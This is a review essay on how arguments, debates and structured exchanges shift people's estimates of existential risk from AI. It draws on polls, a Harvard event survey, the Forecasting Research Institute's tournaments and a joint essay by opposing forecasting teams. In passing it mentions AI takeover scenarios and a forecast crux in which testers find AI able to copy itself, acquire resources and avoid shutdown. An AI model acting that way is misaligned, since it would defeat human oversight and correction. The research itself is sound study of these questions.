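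How compelling people say an argument is also turns out to be a poor guide to how much it changes their estimates. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, run by Nathan Young and a co-author. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then answered again. A dummy argument said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

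In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 points. People changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so some of the changes in both directions were noise.

### A talk at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues also predicted that most people would dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". That is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Soares presented the book at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, and the audience's average estimate of the risk went up.

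*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results from an event that included a talk, an interview and audience questions. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about these risks, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

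About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. They asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely without outside interference. An attendee who expected governments to step in could therefore give a high probability and still think the overall danger was lower.

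People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Counting each answer as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
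|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up by about one range on average and the other six did not move, which accounts for the group's 12-point rise.

Newcomers have the most to learn from a talk, because people who know the arguments have usually taken them into account already. Alexander found a similar but weaker pattern in 2016. Readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, though the difference could be due to chance. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, most Americans are unfamiliar with the idea, so they might respond more like the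 newcomers at Harvard than like the experts. But the Harvard newcomers were unusual in that they started with about the same estimates as everyone else at the talk, whereas Alexander's readers who knew little about AI risk were less concerned about it than the others. Perhaps few sceptical newcomers chose to attend the talk.

The result for experts is very uncertain. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of Kestin's objections especially persuasive, but only two people changed their answers. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people with a great deal of familiarity, there would be about an 8 percent chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up.

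### What the Harvard survey can support

The study had no control group, which Kestin and Soares don't list among its limitations. Everyone heard the same talk, so there is no way to tell how much answers would have changed if people had spent an hour thinking about AI on their own, or had answered the questions twice without hearing it. Kestin and Soares do acknowledge that people might have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing someone argue for it. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result, and Kestin had chaired the conversation.

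The 40 people who answered only the first survey could also bias the result, for example if unconvinced people left early. Their absence probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the average across all 129 people would still have risen by about 4.4 points if none of those 40 had changed their minds.

Kestin and Soares report very large likelihood ratios, such as 512 to 1 for newcomers. Nine newcomers changed their answers, all upwards, which would have a probability of 1 in 512 if moves up and down were equally likely. Kestin and Soares compare this with the hypothesis that every move is upward, which gives the result a probability of 1, but they chose that hypothesis to fit the data. If we instead treat every possible share of upward moves as equally likely in advance, the ratio is only about 51 to 1. Either ratio is good evidence that newcomers' answers rose for some reason, but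 we can't tell from either whether the newcomers were persuaded or were being polite.

The same problem affects their evidence on confidence. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose risk estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But someone who left the hall impressed by the speaker, or eager to please him, might give higher answers to both questions.

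Kestin and Soares's most useful result on polarization, which they mention only briefly, is that people's estimates before the talk did not significantly predict who changed their answer. Before the talk, 43 percent of the matched attendees put the risk below 40 percent, so the audience included some doubters. Only 6 of the 89 people lowered their estimates, and more should have done so if the talk had pushed the doubters further away. This is modest evidence against a backfire effect among doubters who choose to attend such a talk, but the result may not apply to sceptics who stay at home.

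### When opponents get to speak

At Harvard, the person who raised the objections was not arguing for the other side, and Soares could answer each objection. Audiences have moved in the opposite direction when objections went unanswered or came from real opponents.

In the polls by Young and his co-author, some people saw counterarguments below the argument they read. Of these, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. The two versions ran in different rounds of polling, so people were not randomly assigned to them, and the pollsters warn that they did not check the analysis carefully. Still, this seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing the effect of a warning alone with that of a warning and its rebuttal.

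In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held the best-known debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent after it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

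Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end of the debate, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody knows how many people replied. If people who disliked the result of the debate were more or less likely to vote than others, that alone could produce a three-point change.

Before the debate, 92 percent of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but we can't tell from the votes how many did. Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3 percent changed their opinions, because agreement fell by 3 points. Agreement would have fallen by the same amount if 13 percent had switched from yes to no and 10 percent from no to yes. A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who became more or less certain without switching.

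A person can move towards the side they think argued worse. One commenter on von Wendt's article thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but had moved slightly towards Bengio because LeCun and Mitchell's points were already familiar. This is only one self-report, but we should expect a Bayesian reader to respond this way.

These cases fit the finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive, but they support it only weakly because the audiences, years and formats all differed.

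### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read an AI takeover scenario, a counter-scenario, both or neither. Small groups of forecasters have spent weeks discussing their disagreements about AI risk, but those discussions don't test the effect of reading two texts.

Several studies used part of the design. Field randomly assigned people to a near-future scenario but gave nobody a reply to it. Alexander had a placebo group but no opposing essay. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with 42 members of an online discussion group about AI and rationality. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The scenario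 may have raised those estimates, but the sample was small, the scenario was not about AI takeover, and nobody was given an opposing one.

Cost may be one reason the full experiment is missing. Suppose reading both texts raises worried readers' estimates by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers doubtful readers' estimates by the same amount, and each of the four experimental groups is half worried and half doubtful. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that but needed only a few minutes from each. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. Paying 6,300 people at that rate would cost about $104,000, and reading *AI 2027* and a reply would take much longer than 38 minutes. Asking everyone for an estimate before the reading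 would reduce the number of people needed, because researchers could then subtract out many of the differences between participants.

### Language models as substitutes for readers

Researchers could avoid most of this cost if language models answered as human readers do. Some already use models to predict survey results. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce how people's opinions respond to arguments, party loyalties and instructions to be accurate. They gave ten models the same information and questions as the 8,558 participants in four earlier experiments on American policy issues, such as oil drilling and tax cuts.

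For each model, the researchers ranked the experimental conditions by average opinion and compared this ranking with the human one. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The highest value for any model in any experiment was 0.53. Most were below 0.3, and some were slightly negative.

The models did no better at predicting which way an opinion would move. In one of the experiments, people had moved towards their own party's position, but only when they read that the parties were far apart on the issue. The models correctly predicted whether opinions in each condition would rise, fall or stay about the same in 17 to 54 percent of cases, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The models' ratings of how strong the arguments were also matched human ratings poorly. Several models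 declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues left them out of some of the four comparisons, and one model was left out of all four.

This is good evidence against replacing human readers with the models Pate and colleagues tested, but most of those were small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and much stronger models now exist. The researchers also did not tell the models what kind of person to imitate in the main tests. When they added demographic details in one of the four experiments, the results were similar. Newer models given a detailed description of a worried or doubtful reader might do better.

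Current models were probably trained on *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* and many arguments about them, so they cannot respond as first-time readers would. Their developers may also have trained them to discuss AI risk in a particular way. Researchers would have to check the models' predictions by running the experiment on people at least once. Until then, models are more useful for preparing such a study, for example by finding ambiguous questions.

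## Long structured exchanges between people who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and had them argue for weeks or months. Participants spent far longer on the other side's arguments than people in survey experiments do.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and 89 were experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters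 and experts. Later, superforecasters and experts worked together.

The organizers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate, which gave everyone a reason to be persuasive. But the question that divided the groups most was about 2100, which was too far away for the rewards to depend on who was right.

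Participants, including AI experts and superforecasters, exchanged millions of words but hardly converged. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was largest for AI.

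Readers and participants suggested reasons why the two sides had not come closer to agreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that discussion had tailed off, and another saw nobody with much machine learning expertise. If these criticisms were right, well-informed people who concentrated on AI should have come closer to agreement.

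### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in a 2024 report, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The project had 22 participants, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants.

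The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

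The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count, so participants' estimates of this risk should be lower than their estimates of a takeover.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
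|---|---|---|
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 20 percent, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds it shrank by only about 8 percent, from 5.81 to 5.34. The worried group accounts for nearly all of the change in percentage points. The sceptics' tiny rise accounts for almost 40 percent of the change in log-odds, because it increased their odds by a fifth.

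The averages look less like moderation, because both fell by similar amounts in log-odds, which is parallel updating. However, the sceptics' highest estimate fell from 3 to 2 percent, and in a group of 11 that alone could explain their lower average.

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason from outside the project: after GPT-4 came out, they thought governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent. Of the other three, one had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had decided that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

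Rosenberg and colleagues had no control group, so nobody knows how much the news alone lowered people's estimates. The researchers also chose participants for their opposed views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. Both problems probably make the discussions look more effective than they were.

### Why the two groups still disagreed

Poor engagement is an unlikely explanation. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the other side closely matched what that side had written. Worried participants knew the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger relies on theory. Sceptics knew that the worried participants pointed to fast progress, unsolved problems in controlling AI, and companies' incentives to be careless.

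This is only moderate evidence that they understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants whether the other group understood their arguments, and some participants volunteered that it did not. People can also summarize an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. People estimated how likely each event was and what they would then think of the risk by 2100. These are the median answers for some of the most informative events:

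| Event by 2030 | How likely? Worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
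| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

The first event was the best crux for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2 percent and a worried participant who put it at 22.9 percent. If testers found these abilities, the worried participant would rise to 30.5 percent and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If they did not, the worried participant would drop to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22 percent chance that testers would find the abilities, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points, about 5 percent smaller than before. The researchers'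 own measure, which uses log scores, gives 5.35 percent.

The crux would therefore narrow the disagreement mostly because worried people would become less worried if years passed without such a finding, not because both groups would move toward each other.

The second event would probably push people further apart, because it mattered a great deal to the worried group but most sceptics said it would not affect their estimates. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, as we would expect if the two groups trust different sources.

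These figures assume that people can predict what would change their minds, and participants were not very good at this. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because of policy news. The researchers also asked people what their risk estimates would be after two incidents in which AI killed growing numbers of people. The median answer among worried participants was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent when the researchers asked again and gave people about an hour. Events over the next few years could therefore close more or less than 5 percent of the gap.

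The groups disagreed less about whether AI would do great harm than about when. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. Participants also estimated the chance of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being:

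| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The wording of the main question also matters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, which the reader thought was about five times less likely than some kind of extremely bad outcome. But the two groups still disagreed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked a broader question, about the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of people before 2100. The median estimates were 32 percent and 1 percent.

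The researchers' last explanation is that the groups have different worldviews. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Worried participants thought many things would have to go right to avoid one, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it partly describes the disagreement and doesn't explain why some people trust such arguments and others do not.

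### What later events did to the forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
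| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. All four results reflect the same fast progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Experts made larger errors on some climate questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People's accuracy was also almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. So neither side's overall record gives the other a reason to distrust it, though superforecasters have some reason to listen more to AI experts about the speed of progress.

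Superforecasters do seem to have changed their minds about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers about nine months later. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and about twice as much among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by more than half. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date than experts, 2047 compared with 2050, for AI that outperforms most professionals at any mainly non-physical job.

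The groups did not debate each other on the panel, so new evidence about AI probably did more than argument to narrow this gap. However, the panel's members are not the same people as in 2023, and the question was about AI's impact rather than its danger. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century and still thought a catastrophe unlikely, so much of the disagreement about risk may remain even if the groups agree about the speed of progress.

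### The joint essay by the two teams

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams have also tried to find out where they disagree. In July 2025, one member of each team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay based on conversations with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor, and they all edited it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

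Much of the agreement depends on distinguishing today's AI from "strong AGI", which both teams define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and so do virtually everything people do. Both think AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect companies to adopt it gradually, and when AI takes over part of AI research, they expect the remaining parts to limit progress. Both accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

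They disagree about whether that will happen. *AI 2027* considers it more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from real-world use, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides say nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, but only *AI 2027* expects other methods of control to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people.

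The teams agree more about policy. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no AI control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems for now. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret.

The essay is not evidence of moderation, because nobody measured the authors' beliefs before they began talking. The *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later between April 2025 and the essay, but they attribute this to events and a better forecasting model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly further.

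By December 2026, events had already tested some of the shared forecasts:

- **Benchmarks.** The teams thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) that models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that the essay does not mention. This fits the forecast, but a claim that something is "possible" is hard to get wrong.
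- **Working alone.** They expected that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes dozens of AI agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher. This counts against the forecast, unless one researcher's direction means the agents were not autonomous.
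- **New discoveries.** They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem about waves since 1991. If mathematics counts as science, this forecast already looks wrong.

They also expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, and would not be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight by the end of that year. It is too early to judge either forecast. The results so far show that two opposed teams can agree and both be wrong, so their common ground is not certain. When events surprise both sides in the same direction, it is reasonable for both to shift their views that way.

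The journalist Joshua Rothman read both texts soon after they came out and interviewed authors from each team. In *Two Paths for A.I.* (*New Yorker*, 2025), he says he found it hard to keep two such different accounts in mind and still think clearly, especially after speaking to both teams in one afternoon. He gives no probabilities, and his experience may not be typical. But a reader who felt this way might become much less certain without changing their estimate.

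### Scientists who work with their opponents

Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance how to interpret it, are more common in psychology and related fields. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, for example that the results showed when each theory applies.

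No respondent said the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own, but five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Opponents cannot usually both be right about this, so some respondents were probably judging the results in their own favour. The figures are also self-reported, and every respondent had finished or nearly finished a project. People whose collaborations broke down might have described less change.

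These scientists could run an experiment to test their disagreements, while the AI risk forecasters could only exchange arguments about an outcome decades away. Even so, the scientists seldom abandoned their theories, so the small changes in people's views in the AI project are not unusual. Conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 scholars said they would go through the process again, though nine of the 27 had reservations.

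### Arguing the other side's case

Having to argue for a position can change people's beliefs more than hearing someone else argue for it. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested this at international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), they report that debaters' factual beliefs shifted in favour of the side they had to defend, and that they became more confident in its position. An hour of debate with the other side did not remove the effect.

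People in an exchange about AI risk may persuade themselves further if they argue only for their own side, as the tournament encouraged participants to do. Having to defend the opposite side should pull them towards it through the same process.

How people argue for a view they oppose seems to affect how much they change their minds. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (2019), Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker report that people who came up with such arguments changed their attitudes less if they first imagined themselves as someone who held the view. They tended to produce arguments based on that person's values, and did not find those arguments convincing themselves. Participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI likewise summarized the case as their opponents would make it. A sceptic might change their mind more by looking for reasons to fear an AI takeover that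 would persuade another sceptic, such as a dangerous ability that testers had observed.
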